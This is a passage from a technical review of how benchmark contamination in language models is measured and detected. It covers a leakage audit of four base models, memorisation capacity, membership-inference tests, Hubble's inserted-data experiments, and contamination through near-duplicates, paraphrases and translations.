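The November 2026 audit *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found much more direct evidence in some recent models. It tested four public base models (Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base) on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. The auditors let the model continue after its answer until it reached a length limit, then searched the output for other items from the same test set.

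An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, all within one generated item. The auditors ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. They excluded the question in the prompt and the solved examples. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the full reference program, and a different working program did not count. For GSM8K, the question and final number were enough.

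The table shows the share of items each model wrote out for six of the benchmarks, followed by average scores over all 20. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
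| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE often continued through a test set in its published order. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, it generated problems 67 to 70, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. After one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 items it generated matched the test set completely. The order test relies on this kind of memory, so it should give a strong result for ERNIE on these files.

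ERNIE seems to have memorised a particular version of HumanEval. HumanEval+ has the same questions with more thorough tests, and some of its reference programs are different. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it wrote out both the question and the HumanEval+ reference program for only 6.1%. An investigator who measured code length on the wrong version could therefore miss much of the saving on the answers.

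Marking leaked items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this adjustment assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked item by itself, so the adjusted average does not estimate what a clean model would score. The auditors' figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of leaked GSM8K items and 86% of the others correctly, whereas its adjusted score is 17%. For GPQA, they imply about 76% on leaked items and 50% on the others. That larger gap suggests that leakage raised the GPQA score, unless the leaked questions were easier or the model had also memorised some of the others.

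The adjustment also penalises models for some items that probably did not leak. WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous references, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. Each of the four models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of its items, and the auditors warn against treating these matches as leakage. They still count the matched items as wrong in their averages, which accounts for over a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

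These models could serve as known positives for checking the pooled tests, but are less useful as known negatives. For example, all four have a leakage rate of zero on MATH-500 but may still have trained on it.

### Why a reproduced item can still have a long code

Text that a model reproduces exactly can still have a code length well above zero. For most of the benchmarks, the auditors used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. A token can rank first with only a modest probability. The table gives the code length of a 60-token item that greedy decoding reproduces, assuming every token has the same probability.

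| Probability of each token | Code length of 60 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 bits |
| 0.9 | 9 bits |
| 0.5 | 60 bits |
| 0.3 | 104 bits |

All four items would count as leaked in the audit. Even 104 bits could be a large saving if the reference model needed 190.

Conversely, greedy decoding can fail to reproduce an item that the model compresses well. Suppose 59 of an item's 60 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other has 0.45, while a wrong token has 0.5 at that position. The item takes only about 1.2 bits to encode, but greedy decoding picks the wrong token. Random sampling would reproduce the item about 42% of the time.

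For HumanEval and HumanEval+, the auditors sampled four outputs per problem at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favours the most probable token. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this setting raises the first to about 0.92. An item counted as leaked if it appeared in any output for that benchmark, so each item had many chances to appear.

An item scored alone also lacks the context it had in the audit, where it usually followed other items from the same benchmark that could indicate what came next. Without that context, even a model that had memorised all 1,319 GSM8K test items perfectly would need about 10 bits to identify the item, if it assigned them equal probability, and more to identify the text as coming from GSM8K.

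## Items seen once or a few times

Developers usually deduplicate a corpus, removing repeated text, before training on it. This weakens the evidence from code length, because a model saves more bits on a text the more times it trains on it. The model may save enough bits on an item with forty copies in the corpus for that item to stand out on its own, but only two or three bits if deduplication leaves one copy. That is far less than the ordinary variation in code length between clean items.

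Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) explain in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that deduplication can work on whole documents or on passages within them. The makers of SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens, compared the 13-word runs in different documents and dropped a document if its overlap with another exceeded 80%. This halved the corpus. Some developers also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that exactly matches one elsewhere. If forty websites discuss the gardener question, comparing whole documents keeps all forty pages, because the pages as a whole differ. Deleting repeated runs would leave one copy of the 60-token item if all the copies match exactly.

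### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences. These sequences contain no general patterns, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding took 11 bits per token, or 704 per sequence. The group added up the bits that the trained model saved across the dataset.

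The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits, because models trained with a better method might store more.

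At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits. If that capacity were spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, it would come to 0.002 bits per token, or 0.2 bits for a 100-token item, which is too small a saving to detect on one item. If clean items had a standard deviation of 15 bits, as in the earlier pooling example, even an investigator with a perfect baseline would need about 50,000 items before an average saving of 0.2 bits was three standard errors above zero.

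But models do not spread their capacity evenly across texts. Some of it holds general knowledge, and most individual texts leave almost no trace, which leaves room to memorise a few texts well. Storing 200 bits about each of 5,000 benchmark items would take a million bits, about 0.003% of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. Models tend to store more about text that recurs, because that information lowers the loss at every copy. They also tend to store more about text with unpredictable details, because there is more to learn, and to keep more of what they learned near the end of training, because less training follows to overwrite it.

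Capacity also differs from what a model learns from seeing an item once. Morris's group trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so the model saw even a dataset of 4 million sequences about 500 times. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* is a better guide to a single exposure. It found a saving of 0.033 bits per token for scientific papers, or about 3 bits per 100 tokens. That is far more than 0.2 bits, but still too little to identify one short item.

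### A scaling law for detecting members

Morris's group also trained models on deduplicated web text, cut into 64-token pieces, and tried to separate members from non-members by raw loss. They graded the test by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of members that the test flags). Guessing gives an F1 of 0.5. As the training set grew relative to the model's capacity, the score fell along an S-shaped curve:

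F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and r is the size of the training set relative to capacity. The published formula inverts this ratio, which would make detection easier as the training set grows. The version above matches the group's description and predictions. Those predictions imply that r is about 15 times the number of training tokens per parameter.

They checked the law on two larger models with the GPT-2 architecture. For each, they calculated the dataset sizes that should give an F1 of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, then trained the model on datasets of those sizes. The table assumes 64-token texts, as in their other experiments.

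| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 124 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1.56 billion | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.56 billion | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The predictions are close at both ends of the curve and worse in the middle, where it is steepest. Morris and colleagues conclude that this test should do no better than chance on models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary language models. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter.

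This extrapolates far beyond a check that stopped at 7 tokens per parameter. It also concerns the average text in a perfectly deduplicated corpus, whereas a popular benchmark item may have many copies and be longer than 64 tokens. The test used raw loss, with no correction for how easy each text is to predict. A better test might detect training texts that this one misses.

### What many reference models can detect

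*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger test called LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack). The researchers trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so that about 64 models had trained on any given text and 64 had not. The losses of these two groups on the text form two distributions, and the test compares which one the tested model's loss fits better. Because each text has its own baseline, differences in difficulty between texts no longer matter.

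The group trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each model trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. Morris's law would predict an F1 within 0.001 of chance at this ratio. LiRA did better than chance, with AUCs between 54.7% and 69.9%. Adding reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

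Detection was clearly better when a model trained on the same data a second time. The AUC was 62.0% when a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset, and 74.4% when it trained twice on half of that dataset, which kept the total number of tokens the same. In another experiment, with a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 57.3% after one pass over the data to 79.7% after ten.

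Verdicts on individual texts were unstable. For many training texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and changing only the random order of the training data could flip the verdict. Longer texts and those seen later in training were easier to detect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that the scores rank texts usefully, but that the most extreme scores, on which confident verdicts depend, are unstable.

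An outsider cannot train 128 copies of a commercial model on random halves of its data, and so has to use simpler tests. The results of Hayes and colleagues suggest a rough upper limit on how well such tests can detect texts that a model like those they tested has seen once. This limit may not apply to much larger models, since the AUC did not change steadily with size even within the experiment.

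### Hubble's paired models

The best evidence on how detection depends on the number of copies comes from Hubble, the family of open models that supplied the correct scores in the earlier work on spiking the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models in *HUBBLE*, one for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), corpus length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and corpus version (standard or perturbed). The standard corpus was ordinary web text, and the perturbed corpus was the same text with book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark items inserted.

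The group randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer options for the smaller datasets. The benchmarks included MMLU, HellaSwag, PopQA (factual questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks). To make the counts accurate, the group first searched the corpus for existing copies and removed 7,540 matching documents, under 0.002% of the total. When a short benchmark item had a match, they dropped the item instead. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents and never cut it off at the end of a training sequence. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

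The standard model is almost an ideal reference model. It has the same size and tokeniser as its perturbed partner, and it trained on nearly the same text in nearly the same order, but without the inserted items. The saving on an item can still include some general familiarity, because the perturbed model has trained on other items in the same format. For example, the perturbed models gave higher probabilities even to the biographies that the group had left out, which followed the same template as the inserted ones. The items with zero copies make it possible to subtract this effect:

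bits due to k copies = average saving on items with k copies − average saving on items with 0 copies

Suppose items with 16 copies average 150 bits under the standard model and 138 under the perturbed one, while items with no copies average 150 and 149. The saving is 12 bits for the copied items and 1 bit for the others, so the 16 copies account for 11 bits. Because the group assigned the counts at random, the two sets of items differ only by chance in topic, style and difficulty. The only other source of error is random variation between the two training runs, and averaging over many items reduces both.

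### Detection by number of copies

The Hubble group tested how well four common scores separate inserted items from items that were not inserted. The table gives AUCs for MMLU items under models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column shows the same test on the 8-billion-parameter standard model, which was trained on none of the items, so any departure from 50% in that column is due to chance.

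| Copies | 8B, raw loss | 8B, Min-K%++ | 1B, raw loss | 1B, Min-K%++ | 8B standard, raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.0% | 49.9% | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 73.1% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 50.3% |
| 16 | 85.7% | 94.3% | 57.5% | 68.1% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.4% | 74.8% | 88.7% | 45.9% |
| 256 | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.6% | 47.6% |

An item seen once in training is barely detectable, but 64 copies are enough to distinguish almost every item from unseen ones with the larger model. The smaller model needs roughly four to sixteen times as many copies for a similar result. Raw loss also gave AUCs of about 54% on book passages and biographies that the 8-billion-parameter model had seen once, so the weak signal is not limited to MMLU. With this model, the zlib ratio did worse than raw loss on MMLU at every number of copies.

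These scores are computed from the perturbed model alone. Measuring how many bits it saves compared with the standard model should separate the items better. Allegro Lab, which hosts the project, has released the models, their intermediate versions and the inserted data, so anyone can make this measurement.

Pooling scores across many items can also make a single copy detectable. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 52.9% means the average member scores about a tenth of a standard deviation above the average non-member. About 1,700 members and 1,700 controls would then put the difference three standard errors above zero. With Min-K%++, whose AUC is 58.0%, about 220 of each would be enough. This calculation assumes perfectly matched controls, which an outsider rarely has.

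A single copy of an item can raise a model's accuracy on it even if the investigator cannot identify the item. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The gain seldom extended to items from the same benchmark with zero copies, where scores mostly stayed at the level of the standard models and fell on some tests.

### Dilution and timing

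For nearly every kind of inserted text, additional copies increased memorisation less in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Sixteen copies spread over the shorter run are about 3,000 updates apart on average, compared with about 15,000 in the longer run, so the model has more time to forget each copy before the next one in the longer run.

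Applying Hubble's counts to commercial models is risky because of dilution. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as in Hubble's longer run, which would weaken the effect of each copy. But the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and larger models memorise from fewer copies. Bordt and colleagues also found a larger effect in larger models. Among models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a benchmark question raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

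In six more Hubble models, the copies appeared only in one half or one quarter of the training run. Each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation, even of texts with 256 copies. Intermediate versions had memorised these texts, but the model lost them as training continued. When the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

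Bordt and colleagues instead found a stronger effect for questions whose copies happened to fall evenly across training than for those whose copies fell mostly near the end. The two experiments may not conflict, because Bordt's group compared modest random differences in timing, whereas the Hubble group put every copy into one quarter of training. Both groups found the weakest effect for early copies.

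### Why models forget

Forgetting depends on training with new data. Bordt's group exposed a small model to benchmark questions and tracked the gap in loss between those questions and held-out ones. The gap shrank towards zero as long as the model trained on fresh text. When the group instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the gap levelled off above zero. A developer who makes several passes over a small, high-quality dataset late in training may therefore preserve more of what the model memorised.

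One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The share of an old update that remains in the weights after later steps is the product

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × (1 − γ₃λ) × …

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight-decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what is left, and after 100,000 steps about 5% remains. In Bordt's experiments, models forgot the questions even faster than this product fell, and they still forgot some with no weight decay at all.

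The product depends only on the training settings, so the group could calculate it for large models. They estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and that Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, had probably forgotten the first 10%. The formula is a rule of thumb based on small experiments, and it leaves out the influence of early data on all later updates.

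Some sequences memorised early in training do seem to stay memorised. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced memorised sequences through the training of the Pythia models and found that a large share of memorisation happens very early. Continued repetition seemed to protect the frequent sequences from being overwritten. Some rare sequences also stayed memorised, and these conflicted less with what the model learned from other data.

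### Can one exposure be enough?

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that even a small model can memorise some sequences after a single presentation. The model that did so was the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters. Models also needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence as training went on. In 12-layer models, the number needed was proportional to k^−0.7, where k is the sequence's frequency rank, so a sequence ten times further down the ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations.

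According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, ordinary language models often seem to have memorised a text from one exposure when they are reconstructing it from a familiar template. A benchmark question that follows a standard pattern could mislead an investigator in the same way, unless the controls follow that pattern too.

### Contamination without memorised output

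A model can show a saving in code length long before it can reproduce an item. In the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a significant difference in loss, but exact reproduction began to rise only at 16 copies. Hayes and colleagues found a wider gap. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet even the easiest of these to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which corresponds to a code length of about 17 bits for the part the model had to supply.

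*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) compared likelihood scores with CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), a test that needs only a model's output. In CDD, the model answers a question once by always picking the most probable token and 50 more times with random sampling. The test then measures the share of sampled answers that nearly match the first, which should be high if the model has memorised the answer.

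Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH problems, adding one, five or ten copies of a contaminated set. The table gives the share of GSM8K items that each test classified correctly on the largest model. Guessing would score 50%. The LoRA runs trained either few added weights (rank 8) or many (rank 256).

| Fine-tuning | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
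|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With one copy and full fine-tuning, perplexity identified every contaminated item, but the sampled answers showed no sign of contamination. Across nine settings on each of three benchmarks, accuracy exceeded 55% in 7 of 27 cases for CDD, 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-K%. Perplexity and Min-K% were almost equal on GSM8K. On HumanEval and MATH, Min-K% was usually slightly more accurate with one copy, for example 73% against 64% on HumanEval after full fine-tuning.

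These figures are too optimistic for pretraining. The models made three passes over the data, so "one copy" meant three exposures, and they were tested immediately afterwards, before they could forget any of it. Sela also chose the threshold for each test that gave the best result on the items under test, which lifts accuracy a little above 50% even for a useless score. The comparison between the tests is more reliable than the absolute figures, because CDD had the same advantages.

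### Near-duplicates that act like repeats

Deduplication leaves many near-duplicates, which are copies with small edits. If one website changes a word in the middle of the 60-token gardener item, the longest run its copy shares with the original is about 30 tokens. A filter that removes exact repeated runs of 50 tokens would keep both versions, and the model would train on most of the item twice.

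Shilov and colleagues measured how much edited copies of a text contribute to its memorisation. They generated artificial 100-token texts and added a random half of them, along with edited versions of each text in that half, to the data used to further train an existing model. They then measured the AUC for telling the added texts from the others and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same result. Results were similar across four models with roughly 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. An edited version with 10% of its tokens replaced at random counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half of its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

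Other edits also left much of the effect. In one of the models, inserting a random token after every 20 tokens gave a value of 0.83, and inserting ten at each point gave 0.70. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the data gave only 0.48, so the model must have linked pieces across the inserted tokens. Changing the token order reduced the effect more than inserting tokens did, and reversing the relative order of 10% of all token pairs lowered the value to about 0.53.

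If these contributions simply add up, forty copies of the gardener item, each with a different tenth of its tokens changed, would have about the same effect as 24 exact copies. Hubble's results suggest that this could be plenty for detection in an 8-billion-parameter model. An investigator who searched the corpus for exact matches might find one copy or none.

Such families of near-duplicates are common in real data. Shilov's group took 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, despite its document-level deduplication, and searched 5% of the corpus for edited versions. From this they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits in the whole corpus. About 2,500 versions within 20 edits would remain after a further filter for exact 50-token runs. These sequences are far from typical, because the group chose them for being heavily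 repeated. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. But the corpus contains over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies.

Near-duplicates can also spoil the controls. Bordt and colleagues found near-identical questions, or questions that gave away the answers to others, in all the common benchmarks they examined. They filtered out near-duplicates before dividing the questions into exposed and held-out groups. The Hubble group had this problem with ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, in which many items share their first sentence. Random assignment had put some of these related items into different groups. The standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, but the perturbed models scored above 50% even on items with zero copies. Anyone who withholds benchmark items as controls should therefore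 publish or withhold related items together.

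## Items seen only in paraphrase or translation

A model can learn the answer to a benchmark item from a paraphrase or translation while the item's own wording stays almost as hard to predict as before. Such texts, called semantic duplicates, pose or solve the same problem in different words. A Spanish version of the gardener item might share only its numbers, so even a model that had memorised the Spanish text could need nearly the full 150 bits for the English one.

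*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats reworded and translated items as direct contamination, because withholding the benchmark would have kept them out of the training data. It cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items and raised its performance to GPT-4's level. Filters that check for shared runs of words failed to detect the rephrased items.

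### Wording and answer in one example

A code length is computed for one exact string. Suppose a benchmark item has the question "Who founded the Tarn Island lighthouse museum?" and the reference answer "Ada Brekke". The first model's training data contained neither the item nor the fact. The second model was trained on several rewordings, such as "The museum in Tarn Island's old lighthouse owes its existence to Ada Brekke". The third was trained on the item itself. The table gives invented code lengths in bits, rounded to whole numbers.

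| Token | Fact not seen | Rewordings seen | Exact item seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| founded | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tarn | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Island | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| lighthouse | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| museum | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Question** | **45** | **39** | **10** |
| Ada | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Brekke | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Answer, given the question** | **25** | **1** | **0** |

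The second model gives the right name a probability of about one half, so it would usually answer correctly. But it saves only 6 bits on the question, all on words that the rewordings happened to keep, while the third model saves 35. The rewordings have a clear effect only on the answer, where the second model saves 24 bits.

Memorisation can save far fewer bits on most benchmark answers than on an unusual name, and at most 2 bits on the gardener item's answer letter. Any other trace would have to come from arbitrary details that survive rewording, such as the 84 dead bulbs or the wrong options.

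### What models keep from reworded text

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the answer part of this example directly. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, ten times each into the continued training of a partly trained OLMo model. One run used identical copies and another used a different paraphrase each time. They then tracked the log-probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence, such as "Zorgon's leadership" in a sentence about political reform on Mars.

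Training on identical copies at first raised the final phrase's probability more than training on paraphrases did, but the model also lost that gain faster. By the end of the run, the gains were similar. After training on paraphrases, the phrase became almost equally probable whether the words before it came from the original passage or from a rewording. Training on paraphrases can therefore shorten an answer's code by about as many bits as training on exact copies. Chang and colleagues scored only the final phrase, so they did not measure the code length of the words before it.

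Hubble gave a less consistent result. Wei and colleagues trained two extra models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrased MMLU items and biographies. A language model wrote a different paraphrase for every copy. Both models did no better than guessing on the original MMLU questions, so the paraphrases had not taught them the answers. The models may have been too weak. The standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the version trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54%.

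Training on paraphrases did carry over for the biographies. When given every other detail about a person, the larger paraphrase-trained model picked the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When given only the name, the paraphrase-trained model did better than the exact-copy model if the number of copies was high.

Wei's group discuss the accuracy of these models but not how many bits the original questions take. Nobody appears to have published, for any benchmark, how many bits a model saves on the original items after training only on rewordings of them. The measurement would take little work because the group released the paraphrase-trained models. An investigator could score the original MMLU items under the standard, exact-copy and paraphrase-trained versions and compare the total bits.

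Indirect evidence suggests that the saving would be smaller than for exact copies but not zero. The Hubble corpus also included one sentence from each of many pairs with the same meaning. With as few as four copies, the models assigned a higher probability to the inserted sentence than to its partner more often than chance, so at least part of the saving comes from the exact wording. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that a comparison with a reference model detected original Wikipedia passages with an AUC of 90% after fine-tuning on those passages and 75% after fine-tuning on paraphrases.

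Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that semantic duplicates, including translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in training as models become more capable. That could explain why the weak Hubble models gained nothing on MMLU. But the original wording would not necessarily take fewer bits to encode, since a capable model might learn the solution from each version without learning any version's wording.

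### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to find the 100 closest matches to each test item from each of five datasets. They then used one language model to classify each match as a duplicate or not, and a stronger one to recheck the matches classified as duplicates.

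The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a function that does this with different code and variable names. The group's definition of a duplicate is broad, since a match counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, even if the match is more general.

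Spiesberger's group call these figures lower bounds, because they searched so little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some true duplicates. But the first judge also made the opposite error, accepting up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, it would almost always accept at least one of 100 unrelated matches, so the figures depend heavily on how many of these false duplicates the second judge removed.

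Standard decontamination filters removed few of the confirmed pairs. The most effective was OpenAI's search for shared 50-character strings, developed for GPT-4, which removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. Together, all the tested methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

### Gains on items that had no duplicate

The group then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks also included MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent for the kind of semantic duplicate that most raised accuracy on the seen half.

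| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and items without a duplicate gained as much as those with one. Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain on items without duplicates shallow generalisation when it does not extend to related benchmarks. The training examples included worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain could come from learning how that model reasons about such stories. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered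 kind lowered accuracy to 28%. That benchmark is a poor test case because at least half of its puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data word for word.

A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. The group estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates in Olmo's data. They trained three base models, each on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes over the data, the models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 percentage points higher on the other 125 items than after clean training.

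Only the rate per item was realistic in that experiment. Over ten passes, the models were trained on duplicates of each seen item 40 times, and the duplicates made up 5% of the training data. Part of the 11.4-point difference for Olmo arose because its accuracy after clean training fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The evidence from the two Qwen models is firmer because their advantage was already clear after five passes.

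The gains on unseen items are a particular problem for code length. These items had no duplicate of any kind, so the models had no information about them individually. Training on the other half might make the benchmark's style more predictable, which would shorten the code for every item in that style. Randomly withheld items, the best controls for detecting memorised wording, would benefit equally, so a comparison with them would not show the effect. A comparison with fresh replicas would have the same weakness, even if it used accuracy instead of code length.

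### Translated test sets

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested several detectors on models trained on translated benchmarks. They further trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on MMLU, MathQA (mathematics questions) or ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions), translated into one of seven languages. Llama's score on the English version of MMLU was 63.8% before further training, 80.6% after training on the Spanish version and 98.0% after training on the English one. On MathQA, translations raised its score from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%. Results on ARC-Challenge were mixed, and some translations lowered the score.

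The detectors almost all missed the translations:

- The order test gave a p-value below 0.05 in one of 42 cases, when chance alone would produce about two. It had also missed four of the six models trained on the English files, so translation was not its only difficulty.
- Guided prompting, in which the model has to supply a hidden answer option, succeeded on at most 8.2% of items for any model and did not separate contaminated models from clean ones.
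- N-gram accuracy measures how closely a model reproduces the answer options. For Llama on MMLU, it was 10.0% before contamination, 73.3% after training on the English version and between 2.3% and 4.8% after training on translations.

The fall in n-gram accuracy suggests that compression tests could miss this kind of contamination. Heavy training on Spanish text may make English wording harder to predict, so a contaminated model could need more bits than a clean one to encode the original questions. Yao and colleagues made 36 passes over the translated data, so both the higher scores and the damage to English prediction are probably larger than they would be in ordinary pretraining.

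The group's own test, choice confusion, replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. The new options are usually irrelevant, so the question becomes easier for a model that understands it. They may mislead a model that has learned which answers are correct without firmly linking them to their questions. Clean Llama improved by 26.3 points on the altered MMLU, while the Spanish-trained version fell by 17.8. The test detected most of the models trained on translated benchmarks, but it clearly missed one, the Llama trained on the German version of ARC-Challenge, which improved slightly more than the clean model.

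Choice confusion needs a clean model of similar ability to show how much improvement to expect. When Yao's group applied it to public models, Phi-2 improved by only 1.2 points on MMLU, which they took as a sign of possible contamination. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original questions, no better than guessing, so it may have failed to handle the format.

### Possible repairs

An investigator who suspects that a model saw a paraphrase of an item could write several rewordings and measure how many bits the model saves on each compared with a reference model. The largest saving would be a better score than the shortest code, because some rewordings are easier to predict than others. Ertan and colleagues propose combining scores from several paraphrases as future work, but nobody appears to have tested this on benchmark items.

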